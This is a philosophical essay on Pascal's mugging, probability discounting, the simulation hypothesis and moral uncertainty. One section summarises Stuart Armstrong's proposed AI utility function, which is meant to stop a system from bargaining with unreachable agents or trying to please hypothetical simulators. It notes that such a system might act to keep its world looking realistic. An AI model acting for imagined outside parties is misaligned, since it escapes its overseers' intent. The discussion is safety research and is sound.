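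Ignoring improbable states instead of improbable outcomes can lead to circular preferences. Suppose a number from 1 to 100 is drawn at random, and an agent ignores states with a probability below 2 per cent. Gamble A pays $1,000 on numbers 1 and 2, B always pays $10, and C pays $1,000 on number 1 and $1 otherwise. The agent prefers A to B because A has a 2 per cent chance of paying $1,000. It prefers B to C because C pays $1,000 only in a 1 per cent state, which the agent ignores. But it also prefers C to A. These gambles pay the same on number 1 but not on number 2, so the two numbers count as separate 1 per cent states and the agent ignores both. On the remaining numbers, C pays $1 and A pays nothing. Comparing all three gambles at once avoids the circle, but then adding C to the menu reverses the agent's choice between A and B.

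The tail and stochastic versions avoid both problems. The stochastic version counts the $100 prizes in the earlier lottery as $10, so A and B are each worth $5.10. The full expected values then break the tie in favour of B. But in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring improbable outcomes leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, and cites tail discounting as an example.

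### Paying for what one already has

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* examines agents that pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they would face. Kosonen shows that agents using the stochastic or tail version can do this.

Suppose an agent uses the stochastic version with a threshold of 2 per cent and holds a ticket that pays $1 in 98 per cent of cases. In the other 2 per cent, the ticket gives an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1 million. The overall chance of losing the million is 1 per cent, so the agent ignores that outcome and values the ticket at 99 cents.

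If the 2 per cent case comes up, an exploiter will offer to cancel the gamble for free. The agent will accept, because by then it faces an even chance of losing a million dollars, which it cannot ignore. The agent knows this in advance, so it expects the ticket to give it a 98 per cent chance of $1 and otherwise nothing, which it values at only 98 cents. Before anything happens, the exploiter therefore offers, for half a cent, to remove the option to cancel, and the agent pays. It could have had the same ticket for nothing by declining both offers.

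A lower threshold does not make the loss small. Suppose an agent with Monton's threshold holds a ticket that it can later cancel. The ticket pays $1 in 51 per cent of cases. In the other 49 per cent, it also pays $1, except for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of an astronomical loss. The overall chance of that loss is just under one in two quadrillion, so the agent ignores it at the start. If the 49 per cent case came up, the agent would no longer ignore the risk and would cancel the ticket, forgoing the $1. At the start, it would therefore pay up to about 49 cents to give up the option to cancel.

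The agent violates Independence, the axiom that if one gamble is better than another, mixing each with the same third gamble in the same proportion should not reverse their order. Mixing reverses the order here because it lowers the chance of the loss below the threshold.

The agent could resolve at the start not to cancel, and stick to that. Kosonen finds this unacceptable, because in the first example the agent would be accepting an even chance of losing a million dollars, when it could be certain of losing nothing, just for the chance to win $1. An agent that never looks ahead avoids this trap but falls into a reversed one. Smith and Monton answered an earlier objection about sequences of choices by saying that agents should evaluate similar choices together, but that reply is not available here. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, concludes that the trap makes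 discounting less plausible and that much of the argument also applies to other views that violate Independence.

McGee's Dutch book shows that agents with unbounded utility functions can be exploited too, but it requires infinitely many bets, while this exploiter needs only two offers. Monton admitted that he did not have "a perfectly rational, reasonable decision theory to hand you just yet (sorry)".

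### When the credence is one per cent

Even a threshold without these faults would exclude only stories as improbable as the stranger's. Bostrom says in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that he gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability", though he usually declines to name a figure. Suppose an agent has a credence of 1 per cent in an outer world and, if that world exists, an act has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 people there. The combined probability is 10^-8, which is 20 million times Monton's threshold, so the threshold would not change the agent's choice.

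The agent can leave out the act's effects on the outer world only if their probability, given that the outer world exists, is below about one in 20 trillion. Whether the probability is that low may again depend on how finely the agent describes the effects. The broad hypothesis that the act affects the outer world somehow may be probable enough to count, even if each detailed story about what the operators want and how they would respond to the act is not.

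A moderate credence in outer worlds can even make the agent take the stranger seriously again. Suppose the agent uses the tail version, values all happy lives equally, and has a 1 per cent credence that 3↑↑↑↑3 happy people already live in an outer world. An outcome that good is then no longer in the tail it ignores, so it will pay the stranger for even a 10^-100 probability of adding that many happy lives. Kosonen makes the same point about an agent with a non-negligible hope of heaven. The agent can avoid this by measuring each gain against what would have happened anyway, but it must then sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

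### Caring only about this world

Restricting what the agent values, instead of which hypotheses it considers, would work no matter how probable the agent thought those hypotheses were. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 post asked why anyone should care at all about simulated people outside the matrix. The reader argued that we will never speak to them or to anyone who knows them, that they can never break into our world, and that nobody will punish or shun us for ignoring them. Another reader counted anyone who could choose whether to trade with you as a person, and saw no reason to protect beings who never could.

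Expected utility theory is about how an agent should pursue what it cares about, and it doesn't require the agent to care about everyone, so the best case for the restriction doesn't depend on selfishness. If only this universe counts, its physics limits the stakes, and a complexity prior is then enough to dismiss a story as elaborate as the stranger's. This limit is less arbitrary than a bound chosen to defeat the mugger. It also avoids a problem with bounded utility functions, which is that a vast population outside could use up nearly all of the function's range and leave lives here with almost no value.

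But the agent must also be sure of the physics of its own universe. The googolplex people whom dark energy might support in Yudkowsky's story about the Muggle would live in this universe, so the restriction doesn't reduce their importance.

The restriction cannot apply to everything the agent does not perceive, because people care about many things they will never see. They make wills and buy life insurance for families who will outlive them, and most would hate to be deceived about a friend's loyalty even if they never found out. The restriction also cannot exclude everyone who will never affect us. People born five hundred years from now will never affect anyone alive today, though we can affect them, and the stranger's victims are in the same position. Someone who cares about future generations therefore needs another reason to exclude people in outer worlds.

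Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person a pleasant but illusory life, provides some evidence about what people value. In surveys by the philosopher Dan Weijers, only 16 per cent chose to enter it. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, they split roughly in half over whether to leave, except when the life outside was in a maximum-security prison. Attachment to the life one already has probably explains some of the difference. Still, many people say they would give up the only world they have ever perceived for one outside it, which is hard to explain if they value only the world they perceive.

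### Which world is this one?

"This world" is ambiguous for an agent that may be simulated. If it means the physical universe that contains the agent, a simulated agent's world is the one with the computer in it. The restriction then excludes nobody in that outer world, not even people in its other simulations. If it means the people and places the agent deals with, it includes the agent's simulated city but not the building that houses the computer. Chalmers has argued that when a simulated person thinks there is milk in the fridge, the thought may be about simulated milk, and may be correct. This makes the second meaning more natural.

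It also has an awkward consequence. Suppose we ran a simulation with a billion conscious people in it. They would exist inside a computer in our world, so we would have to count them. If they followed the same rule, they would give us no weight and not spend a penny to save us all unless our deaths also threatened them.

Such an agent still cares about an outer world that can end ours, but only as a means, and the most the agent can lose is everything of value here. If physics limits that amount, the stakes can no longer grow faster than their probability shrinks. But the stranger claims to control our universe, so he can instead promise to rewrite its laws and fit 3↑↑↑↑3 happy people into it, or to give his victim 3↑↑↑3 years of happy life. The agent would care about these people and years because they would be part of this world. The limit therefore holds only if the agent also gives little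 or no value to what happens here after someone outside suspends the laws of physics.

### Armstrong's reweighting

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a utility function of this kind for a different purpose. He wanted to stop an AI system from trading with agents it could never contact, which it might do by guessing what they would offer and acting accordingly. One of his earlier methods rewarded the system only for benefits that depended on a random event having switched the system on. Agents elsewhere could not observe the event and would offer the same deals either way, so the deals would earn the system nothing. But if the system were simulated, the event would happen inside the simulation, where those running it, the "lords of the Matrix", could see the event. A system that merely suspected it was simulated might try to please them.

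Armstrong's solution was to give the system a goal that counts human flourishing only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics, lasts at least some number of trillions of years, and has the right limits on causality and the speed of information. He accepted that a detailed enough simulation would fit this description and that the people in it would matter morally. But if the stranger rewrote the laws of physics to make room for his 3↑↑↑↑3 people, those people would not count.

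If every world that breaks the laws has the same constant utility, the system has no reason to prefer one act to another there. It would therefore plan as though such worlds did not exist, and would treat the voice of God booming from every electron as a quantum fluke. Armstrong wanted it to be more competent than this, so he suggested multiplying the utility U of each world w by a factor r(w) for how realistic that world is. The factor is close to 1 for plausible worlds and much lower for miraculous or clearly simulated ones. The expected utility of an act is then the sum, over all worlds, of

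P(w) × r(w) × U(w),

where P(w) is the world's probability given the act. If the system cannot change r, it chooses exactly as if it had multiplied its prior for each world by r. Suppose clearly simulated worlds have a prior of 1 per cent and an r of one in a million. The system at first acts as if the odds against them were about 100 million to one. If the sky then opens, and this is a billion times as probable in those worlds, it acts as if the odds were about ten to one in their favour. It can thus respond to evidence that the Muggle would have dismissed.

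If the system can change r, it has a reason to keep its world looking realistic. An act that exposed the operators might lower r from 1 to one in a million, which would reduce the value of everyone's life a millionfold without harming anyone. Armstrong also warned that ordinary events must not greatly change the balance between realistic and simulated worlds.

The factor r gives little protection against the stranger if utility is unbounded, because 3↑↑↑↑3 is far too large for a factor of a million to matter. Armstrong therefore advised bounding U as well, with the bound set so that the system could get within 10 per cent of it without much difficulty. The bound is then the main protection against the mugging, while r keeps moderately probable simulations from guiding the system's everyday choices. Armstrong acknowledged that every such solution has drawbacks. If we are living in a simulation,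 a system built this way will plan for the wrong world until the evidence is strong enough to overcome r.

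## What influence on an outer world is likely to amount to

How much an agent loses by planning for the wrong world depends on how probable outer worlds are and whether its acts affect them in a predictable direction. The bare hypothesis that we live in a simulation has much better support than the stranger's story, with its 332 bits, which people who dismiss the subject as far-fetched usually have in mind. Even if we do live in a simulation, we would need to know much more to conclude that any particular act would make an outer world better.

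### How probable an outer world is

Bostrom's argument of 2003 concerns civilisations that learn to simulate their own ancestors. He estimated that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take at most about 10^36 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 operations a second. It could therefore run a million such histories every second. Suppose a fraction q of civilisations at our stage go on to run simulations of this kind, and each of these runs n histories on average. There are then qn simulated histories for every real one, and the fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

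qn / (qn + 1).

If only one civilisation in 10,000 ever simulates histories, but runs a million of them, the simulated fraction is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true. Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they have the technology, or almost none of those that have it choose to run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. He saw no strong reason to prefer any of these, so he suggested dividing one's credence about equally between them. He later put the chance that we are in a simulation at around 20 per cent. Chalmers's figure in 2022 was roughly 25 per cent, according to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*.

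Carlsmith discusses two objections to an argument that starts from what computers can do. The first is that if we live in a simulation, our measurements may tell us little about the computers outside it. The second is that it seems arbitrary to trust what our physics implies about planet-sized computers while doubting that the stars are real, since the simulations Bostrom had in mind would save computation by leaving out most of the universe.

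Carlsmith's version of the simulation argument makes no claims about computers. In one example, you wake in a white room with the number 3 on your hand. You read on a sign you trust that ten people are in rooms like this, nine of them simulated, and that each has a different random number. You should be 90 per cent confident that you are simulated, because a 3 is as likely to appear on a simulated hand as on a real one. Carlsmith thinks that most details of our lives, such as the books on a particular shelf, are like that number. So if nearly everyone with experiences broadly like yours is simulated, you probably are too.

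This conclusion only rules out combining the belief that simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated people with the belief that you are not simulated. If you have 20 per cent credence that simulated people outnumber the others by 999,999 to one, you can give a probability of at most one in five million to the hypothesis that they outnumber the others by that much and you are not one of them. But you can still think that such simulations are rare, so the argument does not by itself make it probable that you are in one.

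Someone can resist it by holding that seeing real stars is better evidence than seeing simulated ones, even if the two experiences feel the same. Carlsmith asks this person to imagine being a scientist about to press a button that creates a billion simulated people, each with exactly the scientist's present experiences, including the sight of the button. It is hard to feel sure of being the original scientist in that situation.

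Teruji Thomas, Beckstead's co-author on recklessness, thinks we can go much further. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2021) argues that the odds that you are simulated are at least as high as the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people you would expect if you were unsimulated. In his example, if you are unsimulated, there is a 90 per cent chance that no simulated people like you exist and a 10 per cent chance that they outnumber unsimulated people by 100 to one. The expected ratio is 0.1 × 100 = 10. So for every nine parts of credence you give to being unsimulated in a world without simulations, you give one part to being unsimulated in a world full of them. By the white-room reasoning, you must then give 100 parts to being simulated in the second kind of world, so the odds that you are simulated are 100 to 10, or ten to one. If simulated people outnumbered unsimulated people by a billion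 to one in that world, the odds would be 100 million to one, which is near-certainty.

Carlsmith replies that anyone who has accepted the white-room reasoning need not grant Thomas the 10 per cent. If simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated people, you are almost certainly simulated, so being unsimulated would be strong evidence that there are few simulations. Suppose you give 10 per cent to the crowded world before asking who you are in it. That 10 per cent splits into about 9.9 per cent for being simulated and 0.1 per cent for being unsimulated, and the other 90 per cent goes to the world without simulations. You are then about 10 per cent confident that you are simulated. Both sets of credences are consistent, and they differ in the stage at which the 10 per cent is assigned.

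A drawback of Carlsmith's response is that, on these numbers, someone who is unsimulated should think the chance that simulations will ever be common is only about 1 in 900, however easy they look to build. Thomas acknowledges a weakness in his own argument too. We ordinarily think we know that the universe is vast, old and mostly lifeless, whereas most simulated worlds would only appear so. If that knowledge counts as evidence, it favours the view that we are unsimulated.

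Physics has not settled whether our universe could be a simulation. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argues that a universe like ours could not perform enough computation to simulate another like it. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* describes a published reply, which objects that this does not address Bostrom's premise. His simulators need only enough detail to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything wrong, and an outer world might also have different physical laws.

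A credence between a few per cent and a third therefore seems reasonable, and the stranger is a poor guide to it. But the argument for this range is about civilisations much like our own, in worlds that might hold 10^52 people. It gives no particular support to an outer world with room for 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The case for such a world still rests on our ignorance of the laws outside our own.

### Simulations within simulations

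An outer world may itself lie inside another. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, shows that one universe can in principle simulate a second if the first can contain a computer able to run any program and a computer could calculate how the second develops. Wolpert proves that a universe with both properties can simulate itself, using a theorem by which a program can operate on a complete description of its own code. The simulated universe contains the same computer running the same simulation, and so on without end, with each copy lagging further behind. Wolpert considers it meaningless to ask which of the identical inhabitants are real.

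*Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) argues that each level has less computing power than the one that runs it, so at some depth too little is left to simulate a complex civilisation. Tomasik quotes a calculation by Peter Jenkins that shows how quickly the load grows. If each simulation runs a million more, there are 10^96 of them after sixteen levels, or ten thousand for every bit of information that our universe can hold.

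These results are compatible because Wolpert assumes the computer can add memory whenever it needs more and run for any length of time, and does not claim that our physics permits this. Nesting eventually stops if base reality is finite, but may go on without end if it is infinite.

This mathematics also does not give the probability that we are in a simulation. An earlier version, *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, points out that nobody can assign equal probabilities to infinitely many universes, so we cannot find that probability by counting the simulated ones. It also excludes outer worlds with computers more powerful than any Turing machine. Wolpert's definition of simulation allows the operators to overwrite the program or stop it early, so they can easily influence the simulated world, but an agent here needs to know how it could influence theirs.

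### Ways of mattering outside

*Beyond Astronomical Waste* mentions several ways we might influence an outer world. The simulators may care about us for moral reasons, in which case what we do and what becomes of us could affect what they do. They may also have their own uses for us, such as conversation or play. Or very intelligent beings elsewhere may work out what we will decide, without simulating our universe step by step, and act on the answer. Our choices would then affect theirs even though nothing passes between the two worlds.

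All of this makes influence possible without showing which acts would do good. Kind simulators might respond to how well we treat one another, or they might treat every simulated civilisation alike. One later reader of the essay concludes that we should become people who could safely be given more power, in a way that somebody running a simulation could detect. This is sensible advice, mainly because it would be worth following even if nobody were watching.

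Tomasik also considers whether the simulators might learn something useful from us, and gives three reasons to doubt that our choices could help them much this way. If they want to know about the universe at large, they would do better to build artificial general intelligences than to simulate a world of primates, few of whom do any research. If they want to see how civilisations develop, we help them whatever we do, so no act helps more than another. We may also be one of many simulations, in which case our results matter about as much as one reply to a survey of 5,000 people. Tomasik adds that the simulators' values may be opposed to ours, so we might not want to help them.

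The comparison with a survey is less secure than the rest, because Tomasik also advises people to think of themselves as all their copies at once. If the same person faces the same choice in 5,000 simulations, one decision determines all 5,000 replies, and the influence is no longer small, although the simulators would learn little from identical replies. The size of the discount therefore depends on how much the simulations differ.

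The 2025 post *Our Reality* illustrates the problem of opposed values. It describes a scenario in which an artificial superintelligence with aims alien to ours simulates our universe and many others to learn what rivals it may meet as it spreads through space. A civilisation that behaved naturally would then be helping the simulator prepare for beings like that civilisation's descendants. There is no evidence for this scenario, but there is little evidence for benevolent simulators either.

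Even an act with obvious effects here can have the opposite effect outside. Tomasik hopes to reduce wild animal suffering by reducing habitat. If the simulators compute animal brains in detail and use little computing power for everything else, 10 per cent fewer animals might free enough power to run 10 per cent more Earths, and total suffering would hardly change. The simulators might equally use the freed power for something better. Predicting which would happen requires knowing how much computing power the simulators have and why they run Earths at all.

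### The risk that somebody stops the program

The operators can certainly end our simulation. The philosopher Preston Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that this risk should make us wary of simulating our own ancestors. If simulated people can run such simulations, and the people inside those can too, the demand on the outermost computer grows without limit. Programmers today usually terminate runaway programs. Simulators could instead change the laws of physics or the inhabitants' desires, but that would spoil a simulation meant to answer questions about history. Greene therefore thinks they may well end the simulation.

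To show what this implies, Greene describes Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that simulates her own past millions of times. A simulated Margaret who runs the program is terminated at once, and one who leaves it alone lives out her natural life. Greene gives a utility of 1 to running the program in base reality, −1 to running it in a simulation, and 0 to leaving it alone. If p is the probability that Margaret is simulated, given that she runs it, her expected utility from running it is

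(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the original, so if Margaret runs the program, they probably do too, and she is almost certainly one of them. The result is close to −1, so she should not run it.

That calculation uses evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it would be evidence for. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, and some of its defenders think Margaret's deliberation would never settle. The more confident she is that she won't run the program, the more confident she can be that she is in base reality, where running it is safe. But once she intends to run it, she has reason to think she is simulated.

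We know much less than Margaret about what any simulators would do. Greene replies that scientists would not normally run a collider experiment with even a 0.001 per cent chance of destroying the world, and that an uncertain chance of termination deserves the same caution. He extends the argument to experiments that look for signs of a simulation, such as a proposed search in high-energy cosmic rays. Finding nothing would tell us very little, because a good simulation would show no signs. If the search did find signs, that could ruin the simulation's value to historians, and they might end it. Greene compares this to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded.

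He denies that this is a version of Pascal's wager, since the stakes are finite and the hypothesis is specific. That is fair, but his argument still requires termination to be more probable than a comparably large reward for the same discovery. Current programming practice is a modest reason to think so, and reasons of that kind are unusual in this subject. This one supports caution about two unusual activities, not a general plan for pleasing the operators.

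Greene also holds that we would have strong evidence of being in a simulation if we were about to start one of our own. Thomas disagrees. Suppose base reality contains 100 simulated worlds, and each of those contains 100 more, which contain none. Then 99 per cent of all the worlds contain no simulations. Someone who finds simulations running in their world learns that it is among the other 1 per cent, which may be evidence that it is base reality.

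*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues that the danger is a reason to doubt that we are simulated. A civilisation that cannot rule out being in a simulation has a selfish reason not to run any. Its own simulations might need only a manageable amount of computing power, but their inhabitants may run more, and so on until the load is too great or somebody further out stops the whole series to protect themselves. Advanced civilisations have presumably survived by taking such dangers seriously, so hardly any will run ancestor simulations, and few people with our experiences are simulated.

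The argument lowers Bostrom's q, but if each civilisation that takes the risk runs a million histories, simulated people remain the majority until fewer than one civilisation in a million takes it. The argument also weakens its own support, much as Margaret's caution does. A civilisation persuaded that almost nobody runs simulations would conclude that it is probably unsimulated, and so would have less to fear from starting one. The argument seems a fair reason to lower credence in the simulation hypothesis somewhat, but hardly enough to make it negligible.

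### Helping now or helping later

In a 2001 paper on how to live in a simulation, Robin Hanson instead advised people who might be in one to care less about their own future and humanity's, and "live more for today", because many simulations may stop long before the end of human history. He imagined a party simulated so that one guest from the future could take part. If that guest leaves to walk around the city, the program may erase the other partygoers and create some people for the street.

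Tomasik's point that simulated copies multiply our short-term help gives altruists a similar reason to favour the present, since copies in short simulations have no distant future to improve. Nobody needs to guess what the operators want in order to act on it. His estimate compares L, the value of acts aimed at the distant future, with S, the value of acts aimed at the next century or two. It uses these quantities:

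| Letter | Meaning | Tomasik's figure |
|---|---|---|
| E | Amount of experience on Earth in the near term, in human life-years | Very small beside N: E/N is perhaps below 10^-30 |
| N | Amount of experience that an average civilisation about to colonise space will go on to compute, in the same units | |
| T | How much more it matters to influence a life-year of a future digital mind than one today | 10^4 |
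| D | Discount for the difficulty of affecting the distant future as intended | 10^-3 |
| F | Fraction of N spent on detailed simulations of planets that are close to colonising space | 10^-6 |

The figures are rough guesses. T would be 10^4 if one part in 10,000 of future experience were 10^8 times as intense as ours. For D, Tomasik supposes he might be 75 per cent sure that an act helps in the short run but only 53 per cent sure that it helps in the long run. Subtracting the chance of harm leaves 50 and 6 per cent, which he treats as a tenfold discount. He adds a hundredfold discount because later generations may undo what we do. F (misprinted as T in the paper's heading) assumes that one part in 10,000 of all experience goes into ancestor simulations, and that 1 per cent of those show a period like ours.

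For each real planet like ours, there will be FN life-years of experience on simulated ones. Helping people now does good in proportion to E on the real planet and to FN on the simulated ones, or E + FN altogether. Acts aimed at the distant future succeed only on the real planet, where their value is N × T × D. (Tomasik assumes here that civilisations are simulated in proportion to how common they are.) Dividing the second amount by the first gives

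L/S = N·T·D / (E + FN) = T·D / (E/N + F).

His figures give 10^4 × 10^-3 / 10^-6 = 10^7, so the distant future matters ten million times as much. If there were no simulations, F would be 0 and, with E/N at 10^-30, the ratio would be 10^31. Allowing for simulations therefore lowers the ratio by a factor of 10^24.

They also stop the ratio from growing with N. If N doubles, the future that we might improve is twice as large, but there are also twice as many simulated Earths where people benefit from help now. However large N becomes, the ratio cannot exceed T·D/F. It can fall below 1. If future experience is no more intense than ours, so that T is 1, and if F is 1 per cent, the ratio is 0.1 and helping now is ten times as valuable.

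Nobody can be sure that F is as high as 10^-6, and the chance that it is zero can bring the ratio back to 10^31, depending on whether the agent counts the effects of all its copies or of only one. Suppose the agent has a credence of 1 per cent that F is 10^-6 and 99 per cent that F is 0. If it counts the effects of all its copies, as Tomasik recommends, helping now is worth 0.01 × 10^-6 × N = 10^-8 N on average, and acting for the distant future is worth about 10N, so the ratio is 10^9. If it counts only what one copy does, its help reaches one Earth at most, while it still has a 99 per cent chance of being on a real planet with a vast future, so the ratio is about 10^31. The two methods agree when F is known, so the difference of 22 powers of ten comes from uncertainty about F.

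A further objection is that base reality may have unlimited computing power. Its inhabitants could then simulate whole universes from beginning to end, perhaps every possible history under our laws of physics, and most copies of us might have long futures after all. Tomasik answers that short simulations could still greatly outnumber long ones. Even if they did not, civilisations inside the long simulations would run short ones on their own limited computers. Most of our copies would be in those, and the same calculation would apply one level further in.

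This is a reasonable defence of the comparison between near and distant help, but it leaves out a problem raised by unlimited computing power. The formula has no term for effects on the simulators' own world. Tomasik omits these effects because he has four reasons for thinking we can do little there. Those reasons imply that our influence is small, but not that it shrinks as the outer world grows, unless the number of rival simulations grows too. An agent with an unbounded utility function could therefore accept everything he says about F and still attend only to effects on the simulators' world.

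### Which way to act

These ideas conflict as guides to action. Dai hopes that our successors will look for the richer universes that compute ours, whereas Greene warns that finding evidence of a simulation could lead someone to end it. Hanson's reasoning favours the present, and Jenkins concluded that long-range planning is futile beyond the date when ancestor simulations become common. Yet Dai's proposal requires a civilisation that lasts long enough to become much wiser, and Tomasik's own figures still favour the distant future by ten million to one. Thomas mentions that restricting technological progress might reduce the risk of termination. Such restrictions might also prevent us from learning enough to help anyone outside. Simulators who only want to watch history take its course would prefer that we not consider them.

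An agent could try to weigh these hypotheses as Tomasik weighs long-term projects, by subtracting the probability that an act harms the outer world from the probability that it helps. For an agent with a bounded utility function, the result can be reassuring. In the earlier example, an agent whose range was 10^10 lives had a 1 per cent credence in an outer world and a one-in-a-million chance of deciding its fate, which made an act worth 80 lives. That assumed the agent knew the act would help. If it is 53 per cent confident that the act would help rather than harm, the act is worth about 5 lives. If it is 50.01 per cent confident, the act is worth 0.016 of a life, or about $32 at $2,000 per death prevented.

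So outer worlds can be fairly probable and still seldom affect what this agent does, as long as it has almost no evidence about what would help them. It would take into account Greene's argument, which offers a little such evidence, and good deeds that its copies repeat. An agent that counts every life equally can't ignore outer worlds just because it is unsure whether an act would help or harm them, since the 3↑↑↑↑3 lives would drop out of its sum only if the expected benefits and harms cancelled exactly.

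## Choosing while unsure which remedy is right

Many people are unsure whether their own values are bounded or count every life equally. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident that its values are bounded and 1 per cent confident that they are not. If it averages the two views, weighted by its confidence in each, it will still do what the stranger asks, because the stakes on the unbounded view are vast enough to dominate the average even at 1 per cent.

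Suppose its credence in his story is 10^-100, and five dollars is worth 0.0025 of a life. On the bounded view, paying gains almost nothing and costs 0.0025. On the unbounded view, it gains 10^-100 × 3↑↑↑↑3. The average is about

0.99 × (−0.0025) + 0.01 × 10^-100 × 3↑↑↑↑3,

so the agent pays. Its confidence in the bounded view only divides the stakes by a hundred, and being a trillion times more confident would not help either. Averaging the views applies the expected utility rule one level up, so anyone who distrusts the rule at tiny probabilities has the same reason to distrust it here.

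Carlsmith describes a similar effect when an agent is unsure which decision theory is right. In a large universe, evidential decision theory may count what similar agents do elsewhere as part of the stakes of a choice. Someone who thinks the theory is probably wrong might still follow it, because so much more is at stake if it is right. But Carlsmith notes that this depends on how one compares the stakes under different theories.

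The calculation above assumed that saving an ordinary life is worth the same on both views, which neither view requires. A commenter on *Beyond Astronomical Waste* preferred to scale the views so that the best expected result from following each one alone counts equally. Suppose each view assigns a value of 1 to the project it ranks highest and roughly 0 to the other view's top project. The malaria charity then scores 0.99 and research into outer worlds scores 0.01. Without some such scaling, the commenter feared, ever more extreme views would dominate the decision. For example, a view that multiplied total welfare by an exponential function of the population would eventually outweigh ordinary utilitarianism, however implausible that view was.

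This scaling works for views whose best expected result is large but finite. The unbounded view may not have a finite best result, since de Blanc showed that the expected utility of every policy can be infinite or undefined.

Changing the scale also doesn't help an agent that is unsure about its prior. Suppose it is 99 per cent confident in a leverage penalty and 1 per cent confident in a complexity prior without one. Probabilities already share a scale, so the mixed prior gives the stranger's story at least a hundredth of the probability that the complexity prior does. If the complexity prior gives it 10^-100, the mixed prior gives it at least 10^-102, which is still high enough for 3↑↑↑↑3 lives to dominate the agent's choice. For the penalty to protect it, the agent would have to be almost infinitely sure that the penalty was right.

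### Two envelopes

The choice of unit matters even when the numbers are modest. Suppose an agent gives even odds to two views, one on which outer worlds matter 100 times as much as ours and one on which they matter equally. If the agent fixes the value of our world at 1, outer worlds are worth either 100 or 1, so on average they matter 50.5 times as much as ours. If it fixes the value of outer worlds at 1 instead, our world is worth either 0.01 or 1, an average of 0.505, so outer worlds matter only about twice as much as ours.

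This is a form of the two-envelopes problem. You hold one of two envelopes and know that one contains twice as much money as the other. If yours contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x, so swapping seems better. But after swapping, you could use the same reasoning to justify swapping back. The mistake is to treat x as a fixed unit, although x is a larger sum when you hold the fuller envelope.

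Counting in dollars solves the puzzle about money, and counting lives can solve the puzzle about worlds when the uncertainty is about facts. If our world has a million people and the outer world has either a million or 100 million, at even odds, the expected ratio of outer lives to ours, 50.5, is right. If the outer world has 100 million people and ours has either a million or 100 million, at even odds, we should divide 100 million by our expected population of 50.5 million, which gives about 2. But if two moral views disagree about how much lives in each world matter, counting lives doesn't determine which world's value the agent should hold fixed.

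The choice makes more difference as the possible ratio grows:

| Credence that both matter equally | Otherwise, outer worlds matter | Ratio with our world's value fixed | Ratio with outer worlds' value fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 times as much | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 100 times as much | 90.1 | 9.2 |
| 10% | 10^30 times as much | 9 × 10^29 | 10 |
| 99% | 10^30 times as much | 10^28 | 1.01 |

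A critic of Dai's raised this problem in the discussion of *Beyond Astronomical Waste*. The critic thought that someone with a 10 per cent credence that the two kinds of universe matter equally should not conclude that one matters 100 times as much as the other. The last column of the table supports this. If the agent fixes the outer worlds' value, a credence of p in equality limits the ratio to 1/p, which is 10 here.

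But if we hold the outer worlds' value constant, a different minority view can dominate. Suppose the agent has a 1 per cent credence that outer worlds matter only 10^-30 times as much as ours, and a 99 per cent credence that they matter 100 times as much. On average, our world is then worth about 10^28 times as much as the outer ones. The agent therefore ignores outer worlds despite being almost certain that they matter more.

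An agent could compromise by multiplying the ratios instead of adding them. At even odds, the result is the square root of 100 × 1, or 10, whichever value the agent fixes. But with a 1 per cent credence in a ratio of 3↑↑↑3, the result is the hundredth root of 3↑↑↑3, which is still unimaginably large. Uncertainty about values therefore neither proves that outer worlds should dominate nor prevents them from dominating. The agent still needs a reason to choose a particular unit, or a way to decide without one.

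### The moral parliament

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a method, the moral parliament, that doesn't need a common unit of value. The agent imagines an assembly in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its plausibility. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what they decide. Each delegate only has to judge the options by its own view.

A view with a credence of 1 per cent gets one seat in a hundred, so its delegate can't outvote the others, however high the stakes are on that view. But delegates can trade votes. The delegate for unbounded values might promise its vote on every other question if the parliament pays the stranger five dollars, and the others might think that worth the money. The delegate would then have no votes left to trade, so the next stranger would probably get nothing.

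Dai argued in 2014 that such deals could have a surprising result. People once thought that our universe might support unlimited computation, but the best estimate had fallen to about 10^120 operations. Dai imagined two people who, before the estimate fell, thought it equally likely that the universe could support 10^120 operations or at least 3↑↑↑3. Tom is a utilitarian who cares about the far future, and Eve cares mainly about her own near future. They agree that Tom will give Eve his million dollars if the universe is small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is large. Eve expects to gain $450,000. Tom accepts because even a little more money could do incomparably more good in the large universe.

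Delegates could trade votes in the same way. Suppose utilitarians hold half the seats, a faction that doesn't care about the size of the universe holds the other half, and the chance of a large universe is 1 per cent. The utilitarians offer to give up all their votes if the universe is small in exchange for all the other faction's votes if it is large. This trade raises the other faction's expected share of power from 50 to 99 per cent and doubles the utilitarians' power in the case they care most about. If the universe turns out to be small, the utilitarians have no votes left, so the agent should stop caring about the vast but limited good that our universe's unused resources could do.

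It is doubtful that an agent must honour such a deal. Dai still seemed to care about those resources and had never made the trade. Honouring a hypothetical deal requires the agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before learning how large the universe is, as updateless decision theory recommends. Dai thought this theory might be wrong and that nobody really knew what its mathematics implied for humans.

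A defender of bargaining between moral views later objected that the deal keeps people acting on evidence they have since replaced. On this account, a deal is binding only if the delegates would have made it earlier had they known what the agent knows now. Tom would have refused the deal if he had known that the universe was small.

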